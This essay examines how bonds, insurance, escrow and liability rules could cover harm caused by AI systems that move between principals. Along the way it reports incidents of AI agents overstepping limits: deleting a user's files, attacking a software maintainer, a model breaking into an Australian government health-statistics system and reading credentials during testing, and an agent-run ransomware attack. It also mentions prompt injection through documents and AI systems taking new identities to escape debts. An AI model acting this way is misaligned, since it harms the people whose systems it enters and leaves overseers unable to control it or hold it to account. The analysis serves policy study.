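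Some claims are hard to classify as honest or false. In one of Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues' tests, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address. The system recorded a violation because her address was not on the approved list. A dishonest user could give permission in conversation, wait for the agent to act on it and then claim the payout. Users can also trick an agent into breaking a promise by hiding instructions in a document it reads. The researchers would still pay such claims because they think an agent should keep its promises whatever it reads. Paying them would give providers a reason to make their agents harder to fool, but it would also let a principal take an independent system's savings by deceiving it.

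The depositor can cheat as well. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could make its agent break a promise in the provider's own session, then collect the reserve before any real victim claimed it. They expect the damage to the provider's reputation to discourage this. An AI system that could return under a new name would have less to fear from such damage, and it could have an accomplice file the claim.

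### Safeguards against false claims

One safeguard against baseless claims is to make claimants post a bond that they lose if the claim fails. Suppose a dishonest principal files a baseless claim for $100,000 and has a 7.4% chance of winning, the false-alarm rate in the tests. The claim is worth $7,400 on average, so the bond would have to be about $8,000 to make it unprofitable. It might have to be much larger, because a dishonest principal would pick the cases it was most likely to win. But many genuine victims could not find $8,000, even if they expected to get it back. Courts or a public fund could lend them the money after a quick look at the evidence.

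Another safeguard is to pay claimants only for losses they can prove and send any additional penalty to a public fund or a charity. A principal could then lose money by making an accusation but could not profit from the penalty. This works well for penalties, which exist to deter, but compensation has to go to the claimant, who could still exaggerate or invent a loss. Sending the penalty elsewhere also gives people who suffered no loss less reason to report a breach.

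Recourse relies partly on outsiders to catch false claims. A claimant puts up a bond, b, and a challenger puts up a bond that is γ times as large. Whoever loses the dispute forfeits their bond to the other. If it costs c to inspect the claim, a challenge pays only when the probability that the claim is false exceeds

(γ + c/b) / (1 + γ)

With bonds of $100 each and an inspection cost of $20, a challenger must be at least 60% sure that the claim is false. For small claims, inspection may cost more than anyone could win. In the Recourse simulation, losses rose to about five times normal when nobody challenged inflated claims. When dishonest challengers colluded, they defeated 58% of valid claims. An AI system with its own money in escrow would have a strong reason to challenge false claims against it, but it would need the right to see the evidence and take part in the dispute.

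Neither the depositor nor the claimant should choose the judge alone, and the judge's pay should not depend on who wins. Verifiable agent insurance assumes that the verifier is honest, and its published rules include no way to appeal the verdict that closes a claim. Leibo and colleagues note that AI arbitrators might be cheaper, faster and more impartial than people, but ask what happens when their judgement is flawed. People accept a judge's decision partly because they can appeal it and the judge can be punished for misconduct.

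Someone has to go without the money while an appeal is decided. If the holder keeps it, the victim waits, and the AI system may be unable to use its deposit to back another job. If the holder pays the victim immediately and the system then wins its appeal, the victim may already have spent the money. The holder could reasonably pay small claims at once, since a mistake would lose little money, and large ones after a short delay. A delay would also give other victims time to claim a share when the deposit cannot cover everyone.

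The opposite risk is that a principal refuses to release a fee the system has earned. A program can sometimes replace the judge in such cases. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes an escrow that pays an agent, without the client's approval, once the agent supplies a machine-checked proof that it has met the contract's goal.

These safeguards help only if the evidence shows what happened. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues considered how their system would have handled nine real incidents. In one, an agent deleted files from a user's home directory with a single typed command. The log could show whether the user had approved the command, but not which files it would delete. In another, an agent published an article attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The system could log every word of the article but could not determine whether it was defamatory.

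Copied data is even harder to detect. An agent permitted to read a customer's files might pass on what it learned through a service its principal allows it to use. The exchange would look ordinary in the log, and the people in those files would not know they had a claim.

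## Harm that comes to light after a change of principal

Suppose an AI system keeps accounts for firm P from January to June, then moves to firm Q. In April it sends $100,000 that P was holding for a charity to a stranger's bank account and records the payment as delivered. The charity discovers the loss in October, after the stranger has spent the money. Whether a bond poster pays the charity depends largely on dates in a contract the charity has never seen.

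### What each instrument pays in October

There are two main kinds of liability policy. *Malpractice in Radiology* explains that an "occurrence" policy covers errors made during the policy period, no matter when the victim sues. If the system had such a policy in April, the charity receives $100,000, even if the system stopped paying premiums in June. Some occurrence policies depend on when the damage happened instead of when the mistake was made. Here both happened in April, but if such a policy ended in June, it would not cover a mistake that did no damage until September.

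Under a "claims-made" policy, the insurer covers only claims that reach it while the policy is in force. If the system's policy lapsed in June, the insurer won't pay a claim the charity makes in October. Tail cover gives victims more time to claim for work done before the policy ended.

Q's insurer could also cover the April error. Claims-made policies have a "retroactive date", and the insurer does not cover errors made before then. If Q's policy has a retroactive date of 1 July, when the system arrived, it does not cover the April error. *Professional liability insurance in Obstetrics and Gynaecology* describes "prior acts" cover, which a new insurer may sell to someone who keeps practising but changes insurers. In the charity's case, the retroactive date would have to be in April or earlier, and the policy would have to cover work the system did for someone other than Q.

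The same article explains that a claims-made policy is cheap in its first year, when it covers little past work. The premium then rises each year and levels off after about five to eight years. An AI system that took a new retroactive date whenever it changed principals would keep paying the low first-year premium but have no coverage for its earlier work. It would still satisfy a law that required only a policy in force. A bond requirement therefore has to specify which past work the policy must cover.

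A surety that bonded the system in April remains responsible for what happened that month, even after the bond ends. But many bonds have a "discovery period", a limited time after the bond ends in which someone must discover the loss. American fidelity bonds for employee benefit plans, for example, must allow at least a year. If the system's bond ended on 30 June and allowed a year, the charity would be in time. If it allowed 90 days, the period would end on 28 September.

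Escrowed money can be used to pay a claim only while it remains in escrow. The table assumes that each arrangement covers this kind of error up to $100,000, with no deductible.

| Arrangement | Charity receives in October |
|---|---|
| Occurrence policy in force in April | $100,000 |
| Claims-made policy that lapsed in June | Nothing |
| The same policy with tail cover | $100,000 |
| Q's claims-made policy, retroactive to 1 July | Nothing |
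| Q's claims-made policy, retroactive to 1 January and covering work for P | $100,000 |
| Bond that ended in June, with a one-year discovery period | $100,000 |
| Bond that ended in June, with a 90-day discovery period | Nothing |
| Escrow released in June | Nothing |
| Escrow held for a year after June | $100,000 |

An occurrence policy is the simplest protection, since nobody has to do anything when the system changes principals. But the insurer must set the premium years before all the claims arrive, which is hard when nobody knows what faults an AI system will turn out to have. Claims-made policies are the most widely available kind for American doctors, and insurers of AI systems would probably prefer them too.

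### Tail cover for doctors and run-off cover for solicitors

American doctors often need tail cover when they leave an employer whose claims-made policy protected them. The American Medical Association's *Medical malpractice coverage up for renewal* puts the typical cost at two to three times the premium in force when the policy ends. AMA Insurance, the association's insurance agency, puts it at up to twice the annual premium, paid once. Both estimates come from the same manager at the agency, Chris Albano, so they are a rough guide. *Extended Reporting Period (Tail) Coverage for Malpractice Insurance*, from the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, gives a range from one year's premium to several. A lawyer quoted in The Hospitalist's *What you absolutely need to know about tail coverage* says the tail is usually the largest potential cost in a doctor's employment contract. It can run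 to five or six figures.

The employment contract normally settles who pays for tail cover. AMA Insurance says many contracts require doctors to pay if they choose to leave or are dismissed for cause, and require the employer to pay otherwise. If the contract does not mention tail cover, people usually assume the doctor must pay. Some employers share the cost, and may pay more for doctors who have stayed longer.

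Who pays for tail coverage also depends on bargaining power. In 2004 the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) advised that a new employer that had struggled to fill a post might pay for all of it, while one with several good candidates might pay for none. The Hospitalist's *Who Pays the Premium?* says that employers are more likely to pay in specialties where recruitment is difficult. An AI system may have little bargaining power, because a principal can often find another system running on the same model.

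The evidence that tail cover discourages doctors from moving is thin. Garvey, in *5 things resident physicians need to know about tail insurance*, says that it could "hinder their ability to change jobs for years", but doesn't say how many doctors have stayed because of it. Albano says his agency often hears from departing doctors who had not realised how much they would have to pay. The cost could not have affected their decision until they learned of it, though it might have changed their minds then. Contracts may still deter doctors from moving, because they often charge those who leave voluntarily and reward those who stay.

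For the AI system in the invented example, full cover costs $2,600 a year if the insurer can verify its precautions and $13,000 if it cannot. A tail at two to three times the premium would cost $5,200 to $7,800 for a verified system and $26,000 to $39,000 for an unverified one. An unverified system with $20,000 in savings could not afford a tail. If a verified system changed principals every six months and needed a new insurer each time, two tails a year at twice the premium would cost it $10,400 on top of its ordinary cover.

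The system could avoid most of this by keeping its own policy, with its original retroactive date, when it moved from P to Q. It would then need tail cover only if it stopped working or changed insurers without buying prior acts cover. An AI system whose principals supply its insurance would have to arrange cover for its past work each time it changed principals.

Doctors have a strong reason to buy tail coverage, which insures them against claims made after their policy ends, because without it they could lose their savings in a patient's lawsuit. The Doctors Company reports that the number of American malpractice verdicts of $10 million or more rose by about 67% between 2013 and 2023. An AI system with few assets has much less to lose, so it might leave a principal without buying tail coverage unless the law required it.

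In England, when a law firm closes without a successor, the Solicitors Regulation Authority's rules require its insurer to cover claims made about its work over the next six years. This "run-off cover" commonly costs the firm's owners around three times its last annual premium, but the insurer must provide it even if they never pay. If another firm takes over the practice, that firm's insurer normally takes on the claims.

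An employed solicitor who moves to another firm usually buys no cover for past work, since the old firm's insurance covers what its former employees did there. The cost of run-off cover could discourage an owner from closing a firm, but an employee who leaves does not pay it. If P were insured on these terms, the charity would be paid and the AI system could move to Q without paying for cover. A similar rule for AI systems that hold their own policies could make the insurer automatically cover claims made after the policy ends and collect the premium later. The insurer would then bear the risk that the system never paid, and would probably raise every system's premium to account for it.

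### Whom the claim follows

An insurer pays only if someone it insures is liable, so legislators or courts must also decide whether the charity has a claim against P, Q or the AI system.

At common law, an employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job. The claim stays with that employer when the employee leaves, although the victim can usually sue the employee as well. If the law treated the AI system like an employee, P would owe the charity $100,000 even after letting the system go. That would give P a reason to supervise the system while P can still prevent errors. Q would owe nothing, because it had no chance to stop the mistake. The charity would go unpaid only if P had closed or run out of money and nobody had insured its past work.

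Courts have had to adapt the rule for employees whom one business lends to another. In a 1946 English case, a harbour authority hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver injured someone. The hire contract described the driver as the stevedores' employee, but the House of Lords held the harbour authority liable because it still controlled how he worked the crane. In 2005 the Court of Appeal went further in *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer*, holding two companies liable in equal shares for a flood caused by a worker they were both supervising.

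These cases would help if P had lent the system to Q while continuing to direct its work. They would also apply to a developer that rents out an AI system but keeps control of its instructions. They help less when the system has left P altogether, because P has no control over the system in October and Q had none in April.

Under Roman law, a claim for damage caused by a slave attached to the slave. The owner could either pay for the damage or hand the slave over to the victim. If the owner sold the slave before the victim sued, the new owner faced the same choice. Sellers in the market had to declare whether a slave was subject to such a claim. If the slave had since been freed, the victim could sue the former slave directly.

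If a claim followed an AI system in the same way, Q would have to answer for the April error. The charity would have someone to sue even if P had closed, and Q would have good reason to investigate the system before hiring it. But P would have a reason to dismiss a careless system before anyone found its mistakes. Q could not hand the system over to the charity without treating it as property. If Q could escape the claim by dismissing the system, the next principal would inherit it, and no principal would knowingly hire the system until someone paid the claim.

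The Roman rule also assumes that a wrongdoer can be in only one place. If the system had sent one copy of itself to Q and another to a third firm, the law would have to specify whether both firms owed the charity $100,000, or only the one whose copy kept the memory of working for P.

A similar difficulty affects AI systems whose owners cannot be traced. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that the law should often award such a system to the first party that gains access and takes control. He proposes that governments or charities offer bounties when taking control costs more than it is worth. If claims for past harm came with the system, the new owner might inherit a debt of unknown size, and the bounty would have to be larger. A government could free the new owner from those claims, but would then need another way to pay the victims.

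Under maritime law, when a negligently handled ship hits another, the victim can acquire a "maritime lien", a right against the ship itself. In *The Bold Buccleugh*, a British case of the early 1850s, the court held that such a lien survives a sale, even to a buyer who knew nothing about the collision. If a court arrests the ship, the owner can free it by posting security, usually a bond or a guarantee, and the victim then pursues the claim against the security.

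In October the charity might similarly ask a court to suspend the AI system's right to operate. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize an AI agent's registered title, meaning its legal permission to take part in the economy. The system, or Q, could restore the permission by posting $100,000 as security. Only systems facing a claim would have to do this, so money would not be tied up in advance for every AI system.

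Holding a ship until its owner posts security works because the ship is valuable and a court can sell it if the owner posts nothing. Permission for one particular AI system to work may be worth nothing to anyone else, so suspending that permission puts pressure on the system but raises no money. A system with $20,000 might be unable to post the security, and it could not earn the rest while suspended. It would then need someone else to post the bond, when such a person would be hardest to find.

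Suspension also hurts Q, because the system may be in the middle of a job for it, and a claimant could use the threat of suspension to extract a settlement. Under English law, shipowners can generally recover damages for a mistaken arrest only if the claimant acted in bad faith or with gross negligence. A rule for AI systems could require claimants to show some evidence before a suspension, and let a system keep working on existing jobs while a court considers the claim.

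### Paying out of future earnings

A system that cannot pay in October may be able to pay later. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an interview by Filan, Salib points out that the law need not let every kind of debtor declare bankruptcy. Bankruptcy often frees people and companies from debts that exceed their assets, but a court could instead make an AI system pay a judgment over time from its earnings. Salib expects AI labour as a whole to become extremely valuable, which would make judgment-proof systems less of a problem. He concedes that some systems might not earn much and that he is not an expert on bankruptcy.

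Suppose the AI system pays the charity its $20,000 in savings and still owes $80,000. If it earns $20,000 a year after its running costs and must hand over half, it will take eight years to clear the debt without interest, or almost ten with interest at 4%. Filan observes that an AI system may have a "shelf life" because developers keep releasing better ones. If this system stopped finding work after three years, the charity would have received only $50,000.

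A surety or insurer could bear that risk more easily than the charity. It could pay $100,000 immediately, collect from the system over several years, and spread its losses across many systems. The system's future earnings are therefore more useful as security for whoever posts the bond than as the victim's only source of payment.

The debt need not stop the system from moving. A court could order whichever principal the system worked for to send half of the system's surplus earnings to the charity. The system would gain less by moving, though. If Q offered $4,000 a year more than P, the system would keep only $2,000 more. Some principals might also avoid a system that came with a court order and extra paperwork.

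The debt would restrict the system more if the creditor could veto its moves. A creditor might ask for a veto on the grounds that a new principal was unreliable or paid too little. A principal could also buy the debt from the charity and demand full payment if the system tried to leave. The law could prevent both by giving creditors a share of earnings but no say over where the system works, and by barring principals from buying their own workers' debts.

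Without any prospect of bankruptcy, a large debt would also give the system a strong reason to reappear under a new name. If it owed $10 million and earned $20,000 a year, honest work would never clear the debt. Leibo and colleagues compare the new identity to a "phoenix company", which a business owner sets up to escape an old company's debts. Ending the debt after a fixed number of years would weaken the temptation, but the victims would lose whatever remained unpaid.

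### When both principals helped to cause the harm

The April error happened entirely at P, but a system that remembers its work can also carry a mistake from one principal to another. Suppose P told the system to treat a matching name as proof of who owns a bank account, and the system kept following that instruction after it moved to Q. Suppose also that Q switched off a check that would have caught a wrong account number. In September the system sends a stranger $100,000 that Q was holding for a school.

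Q's insurer might refuse the claim even though the payment was made while its policy was in force. Many claims-made policies treat related errors as one claim and date it from the first error. If the system had made the same mistake at P, the insurer could argue that the series began before the policy's retroactive date. P's insurer could reply that its policy ended in June. To protect the school, the law could make either insurer pay first and let the two argue about their shares afterwards.

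The two principals may have a similar dispute. Salib notes that courts can divide liability between several parties or make each responsible for the whole. If a court held P 75% responsible and Q 25%, and P had closed without insurance, the school would receive only $25,000 under divided liability. If each were responsible for the whole, Q would have to pay the school the full $100,000 and could try to recover P's share, so Q would bear the risk of P's failure. Principals might then avoid AI systems that had worked for small or unstable firms.

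Each principal's contribution may be easier to measure with software than with a human employee, because investigators can rerun a saved copy under different conditions. Suppose the copy sends money to the wrong account in 12% of test runs. Without P's instruction it does so in 3%, and with Q's check switched on it does so in 2%. Removing the instruction would therefore prevent three-quarters of the errors, and switching on the check would prevent five-sixths. These shares add up to more than 100% because most of the errors happened only when the instruction was present and the check was off. A court could conclude from the test that both principals contributed to the harm, but it would need some other basis for dividing the bill between them.

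Rerunning the system also requires a saved copy from the right date and access to private data from both firms. The underlying model may no longer exist. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) discusses AI agents whose owners have died or disappeared. It notes that developers retire and replace models while an agent's memory keeps growing, so the agent's behaviour drifts from what its owner intended. Agents in one project, Spore.fun, developed differing ideologies just from exposure to social media. P could cite such drift in its defence, arguing that what the system learned at Q had replaced whatever P taught it.

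More than two parties may be involved in the harm. Leibo and colleagues point out that an agent can combine a base model from one company, further training from another and data from a third. They compare the legal problem to "credit assignment" in machine learning, which means working out which part of a system produced a good or bad result. Salib suggests that the developer could share the liability if it trained the model negligently.

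A suit that California filed on 16 November 2026 tests how far a developer's duties extend. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the suit concerns several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. As under the Hawley–Murphy bill, the developer's liability would not depend on where an AI system was working when the harm came to light.

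Blycha and colleagues also describe a rule from the Tang Code, a seventh-century Chinese law code, for mistakes that passed through several officials. The rule divided liability among the grades of officials involved and placed most of the blame on whoever made the original error. Under a similar rule, P might owe more than Q for the school's loss because P gave the bad instruction. Q could reply that switching off the check was a separate error.

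### Ending the system's authority to act

Blycha and colleagues' Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) takes a different approach to AI agents that leave their principals. Every agent would have an entry in an independent register linking it to a responsible person or company, and would carry a digital credential showing what it was authorized to do. Before each significant action, separate software called a "legal interlock" would check the action against the agent's instructions and contracts, and could allow it, block it or refer it to someone else.

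If P ended the system's authority in June, its credential would become invalid, along with those of any agents it had created. Banks and businesses using AULA would refuse to deal with it once they learned of the change. Credentials would also expire, so if each lasted a day, a business that hadn't learned of the change could rely on an old one for a day at most. An agent might also have to contact its home system at set intervals, and would lose its authority if it didn't. This would stop an agent whose owner had died, even if nobody had noticed the death.

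The expiry date protects P as well. At common law, a principal that has presented someone as its agent can be bound by what the agent does after the agent's authority ends, if the other party was not told. In the English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a husband who had become insane was liable for goods that his wife kept ordering from a trader who did not know of his condition. An AI system could deal with thousands of businesses before an ordinary notice reached them.

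AULA would do little by itself to compensate the charity. The system had P's authority in April, and ending that authority in June does not recover the $100,000. The records would help the charity prove which instructions the system was following and that P was responsible, but payment would still depend on P having assets or on someone having posted a bond. Blycha and colleagues expect contracts between businesses to specify a guarantee, escrow or insurance, but they leave harm to people outside those contracts largely to ordinary law.

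P and Q could arrange to transfer the system, and the register would record the new responsible party. The system could not choose to move to Q itself, because AULA would not register an agent that acted for itself. Every entry needs an identifiable person or company responsible for the agent. Blycha and colleagues say the design could attach obligations directly to an AI system if the law recognised it as a person, but they leave open whether the law should.

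Until then, a detached agent would be like a medieval outlaw, as Leibo and colleagues say of agents that lose their registration. Other agents would refuse to serve it, so it would have to work in the informal economy or not at all. It could then earn no lawful income to repay people it had already harmed. An AI system running on its own hardware could also keep dealing with anyone who did not check credentials. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and have not yet published the simulations they plan to use to test the design.

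Expiring credentials could also support a bond requirement if the law allowed AI systems to choose their principals. The register could renew a system's credential only while the system had cover for its past and present work. Before leaving P in June, the system would have to show a policy reaching back to January, tail cover, or a deposit that nobody could withdraw for several years. Otherwise, its credential would lapse before it started work for Q. The charity's protection would therefore not depend on anyone remembering to arrange it.

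## What a payout leaves unanswered

If the AI system in the last example had kept its coverage, the charity would get its $100,000 back. Its trustees might still want to know why the system paid a stranger, whether firm P had ignored a warning, and whether the system is now handling another charity's accounts. They could not learn this from the payout. Some harms are also too large for any bond poster to pay for.

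### Which responsibility gaps money can close

Philosophers speak of a "responsibility gap" when a machine causes harm and no person seems to be responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the term covers four separate problems:

- **Culpability.** Nobody deserves blame, because nobody intended, foresaw or could have prevented the harm.
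- **Moral accountability.** People cannot explain their own actions to others. A doctor who relies on an AI system's diagnosis, for example, may be unable to give a patient the reasons for it.
- **Public accountability.** Officials cannot explain a decision to the public, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software and won't disclose how it works.
- **Active responsibility.** The people who build or use an AI system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out.

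The table applies this division to the charity's loss.

| Gap | How it might arise | Effect of paying the charity $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody at P could have foreseen the error | Makes good the loss, without settling whether anyone was to blame |
| Moral accountability | P's staff cannot say why the system chose that account | None |
| Public accountability | P was distributing government grants, and officials cannot explain the loss | None |
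| Active responsibility | P never thought it was its job to test the system | Gives P a reason to test the next one, if P bears some of the cost |

A payout helps most with culpability, because compensating victims is one purpose of finding someone at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list others, including expressing condemnation, reinforcing shared norms and discouraging people from doing the same again. A bond that pays regardless of fault gets money to the victim sooner, but it removes the victim's main reason to find out who was at fault. The bond poster may investigate to set its next premium, but it has no reason to publish what it learns.

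Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the belief that new liability rules can close these gaps by themselves "legal solutionism", and they warn that proposals such as no-fault compensation and legal personhood for robots risk encouraging it. They point out that liability requires provable harm, so a company that takes a reckless risk pays nothing if no harm results. Insurance partly solves this, since an insurer that can observe the risk charges for it before anything goes wrong. They also note that some companies can easily afford any fine or compensation, and suggest that public blame or political action may sometimes work better on them.

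Some philosophers think that certain gaps in responsibility are acceptable. Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, observe that bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable care. Society accepts that nobody is to blame if the risk was as low as technology allowed and no group bore an unfair share of it. If the charity's loss was an accident of this kind, compensation may be all it can reasonably demand.

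Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some responsibility gaps are unavoidable, but argue that nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable care with AI, and that engineers should not decide it alone. A bond requirement would give insurers a say. Insurers are independent of the engineers, but would have little reason to worry about harms that don't lead to claims.

### Answering to a parliament

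An incident in Australia in June 2026 caused little obvious financial loss but left much to explain. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, OpenAI had asked a model, during internal training and evaluation, to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it entered non-public parts of a government system, where it ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and saved files of its own.

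The system was a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said the model had not opened any personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the company learned of the breach in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney and apologised.

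Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take their definition of public accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Under it, someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which can question them and pass judgement, and they may face consequences. Bovens had public officials in mind, but the hearing put a private company in much the same position.

Kwon explained the delay by saying that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, when asked why the company had not contacted ministers, he said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

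Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if one uses the internet in a way it should not. This had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI was also reviewing tests back to November 2025, which meant searching about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day.

The consequences are less clear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend the hearing, and the government was still considering at the time whether the breach had broken Australian law.

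A bond might have paid for the government's investigation, but only if someone had made a claim. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. Compensation can therefore depend on someone giving an account of what happened.

Suppose the model had been free to choose its principal and had left OpenAI in July. OpenAI could still have explained its records from June, but it could no longer have monitored or retrained the model. The new principal could have monitored the model but would have known nothing about June. A surety could neither have explained the June records nor monitored the model. The model might have answered questions itself, but the committee would have needed someone else's records to check its answers.

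A bond requirement could help by making cover conditional on these duties. Before a system left, its principal would have to store its logs with a neutral party and name someone to answer questions about its work. The system would have to cooperate with any inquiry or lose its cover.

### Whether a fund would shield companies

The best-known objection to legal personhood for robots is that companies would use it to avoid liability. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider new liability rules. Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, describes compulsory insurance for robots and a fund to compensate victims when insurance did not. In the long run, the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused. For the time being, Parliament said, responsibility must lie with a human (RENFORCE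 Blog, 2018).

According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, a manufacturer, programmer or owner that paid into the fund could limit its own liability, which makes the objection stronger.

In the same resolution, the European Parliament (2017) said that future law should not restrict damages solely because a non-human agent caused the harm, though this did not cover property damage. A limit on liability for companies that contributed to a fund would arguably fit that wording, since it would depend on the contribution and not on who or what caused the harm.

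In April 2018 more than 150 experts from 14 EU countries signed an open letter against electronic personhood, arguing that it would let manufacturers escape responsibility, according to MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018). Euronews (2018) quotes the letter as calling the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". Bryson, Diamantis and Grant had already concluded in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017) that the difficulty of holding electronic persons to account outweighed the "highly precarious" moral interests that personhood might protect. In 2020 the European Parliament itself said that AI systems had no legal personality.

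Suppose an AI system with a $100,000 bond causes $1 million of harm because its developer trained it carelessly. If the victims can sue the developer, they can recover the whole loss. If the law treats the system as the only wrongdoer, they receive only the $100,000 bond. The developer avoids paying the other $900,000 and would have less reason to train the next system carefully.

Governments set up the International Tin Council to support the price of tin, and gave it a legal personality of its own. In 1985 it ran out of money, owing its creditors hundreds of millions of pounds. The House of Lords held in 1989 that the member governments did not have to pay the council's debts, though they later settled for part of the sum.

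Hadfield and Koh (2025) write that if people could sue AI agents, the law would have to require those agents to hold assets that a court could seize. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing 2026) quotes them with approval and reports an earlier warning by the law professor Lynn LoPucki that companies run by algorithms could help people evade responsibility.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that when an object causes harm, the law normally traces responsibility to a person, such as its manufacturer or owner. If an AI system becomes a legal person, a court could trace responsibility no further than the system.

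But lawmakers can require a fund behind an AI system without releasing its developer from liability, just as compulsory motor insurance does not protect a carmaker that sells cars with faulty brakes. The victims in the example would then collect $100,000 from the bond quickly and sue the developer for the other $900,000.

Brensing's own design keeps both kinds of liability. An AI system would operate through a limited-purpose company, and a human-controlled holding company above it would bear ultimate liability. He is preparing a pilot using limited companies in the EU. But the holding company would also keep control, so the AI system could not leave it for another principal.

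If an AI system could leave its developer, the developer would have to keep some liability for the system after it no longer controlled it. If that liability had no limit, developers would have good reason never to let a system leave, or to build only systems that did not want to. Systems might then have a legal right to choose their principals but rarely exercise it.

### Sharing liability with a negligent developer

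Salib proposes making the AI system liable for what it does and the developer liable for negligence in training it. In his interview with Filan, he argues against putting all the liability on the developer, because liability should fall on whoever can most easily prevent the harm. Once a system works for itself, its developer has few ways to change its behaviour, and the law might even forbid the developer to interfere. But some liability gives the developer a reason to instil good values in the system before releasing it.

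A bond paid for by the AI system would not give the developer that reason. In the earlier example, 10,000 careful copies of one model cause $20 million of harm a year. Suppose $5 million of extra training would have halved this. The savings of $10 million a year would go to the copies and their insurers, and a copy cannot go back and pay for better training. If developers took a share of what their systems earned, as Salib and Goldstein suggest, they would benefit from lower premiums, but only in proportion to their share.

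If a developer that skipped the training had to pay for the harm the training would have prevented, spending the $5 million would be cheaper. But negligence would be hard to prove. A court would have to decide what training a reasonable developer would have done, in a field where methods change every few months, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's files. A charity that had lost $100,000 could not easily afford such a case.

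An insurer that pays a victim can usually take over the victim's right to sue anyone else responsible. The charity would be paid first, and the insurer could then try to recover the money from the developer, especially if it had paid many similar claims. Used this way, the fund would make it easier to hold the developer to account.

### When harm has a known price

A fixed payment can make a forbidden act look like something for sale. Suppose an AI system could earn $150,000 by copying a company's confidential files, at a cost to the company of $100,000. If the system expects to lose only its $100,000 bond, copying the files is profitable. Most people would call this theft, even though a simple economic calculation would show a $50,000 gain for society.

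The standard evidence that a price can encourage bad behaviour is *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. For 20 weeks, they counted the parents who collected their children late from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. From the fifth week, six of the centres charged parents who were more than ten minutes late 10 shekels (about $3) per child. Lateness at those centres rose to about twice its earlier level, while at the other four it did not change. The six centres dropped the fine in week 17, but lateness stayed high.

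Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. One is that parents had felt guilty about keeping teachers waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. The other is that parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, learned from the fine that the worst consequence was small, and remembered this after the fine ended.

The study was limited to ten centres in one city and one very low fine, and it followed parents for only four weeks after the fine ended. Each late collection cost less than 1% of the monthly fee, which was about 1,400 shekels. A fine of 200 shekels might well have reduced lateness.

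Later evidence also suggests that fines can reduce the behavior they penalize. Haselhuhn and colleagues (2012) studied customers of a video-rental business and found that those who had paid a late fee were more likely to return their next videos on time. Larger fees had a larger effect, but the effect faded quickly.

A bond cannot license harm for an AI system that simply weighs costs against gains if all the other penalties stay in place, because it only adds a cost. It could license harm if it replaced those penalties, or if people treated its limit as the most anyone would owe. An AI system that learned its habits from human writing might react more like the parents. The people who deploy it might too, if they come to think of accidents as the insurer's business.

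The law can reduce this danger by keeping payment for harm separate from permission to work. Victims could claim more than the amount of the bond, and an AI system that deliberately caused harm could lose its licence to work even if the bond had covered the whole loss.

### Losses beyond any bond

The security firm Sysdig has reported what it believes to be the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. In *Agentic AI and the law*, Artzt and deVadoss write that the agent got in through a flaw that already had a fix, took more than 600 actions, and destroyed a database without keeping the key needed to recover it. They worry that someone could cheaply repeat such an attack against thousands of targets with the same flaw. Insurers struggle to cover losses that happen together, and Artzt and deVadoss suggest nuclear power as a precedent.

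No insurer in the 1950s would offer unlimited cover for a nuclear accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The operator of each nuclear power site must now buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With around 95 reactors, total cover is roughly $16 billion.

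The industry's liability ends there. Congress has promised to consider what else victims should receive but has set no money aside. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and no accident has reached the second layer. But compensation for the Fukushima accident in Japan has passed 10 trillion yen, several times the American limit.

A second layer would not work if AI systems had to fund it themselves. If 10,000 copies of one model failed together and caused $1 billion of harm, the copies that caused the harm would also have to pay for it. With $20,000 each, they could raise at most $200 million. Developers could contribute far more, and each would then have a financial reason to worry about its competitors' safety. But they would again have to pay for systems they no longer controlled.

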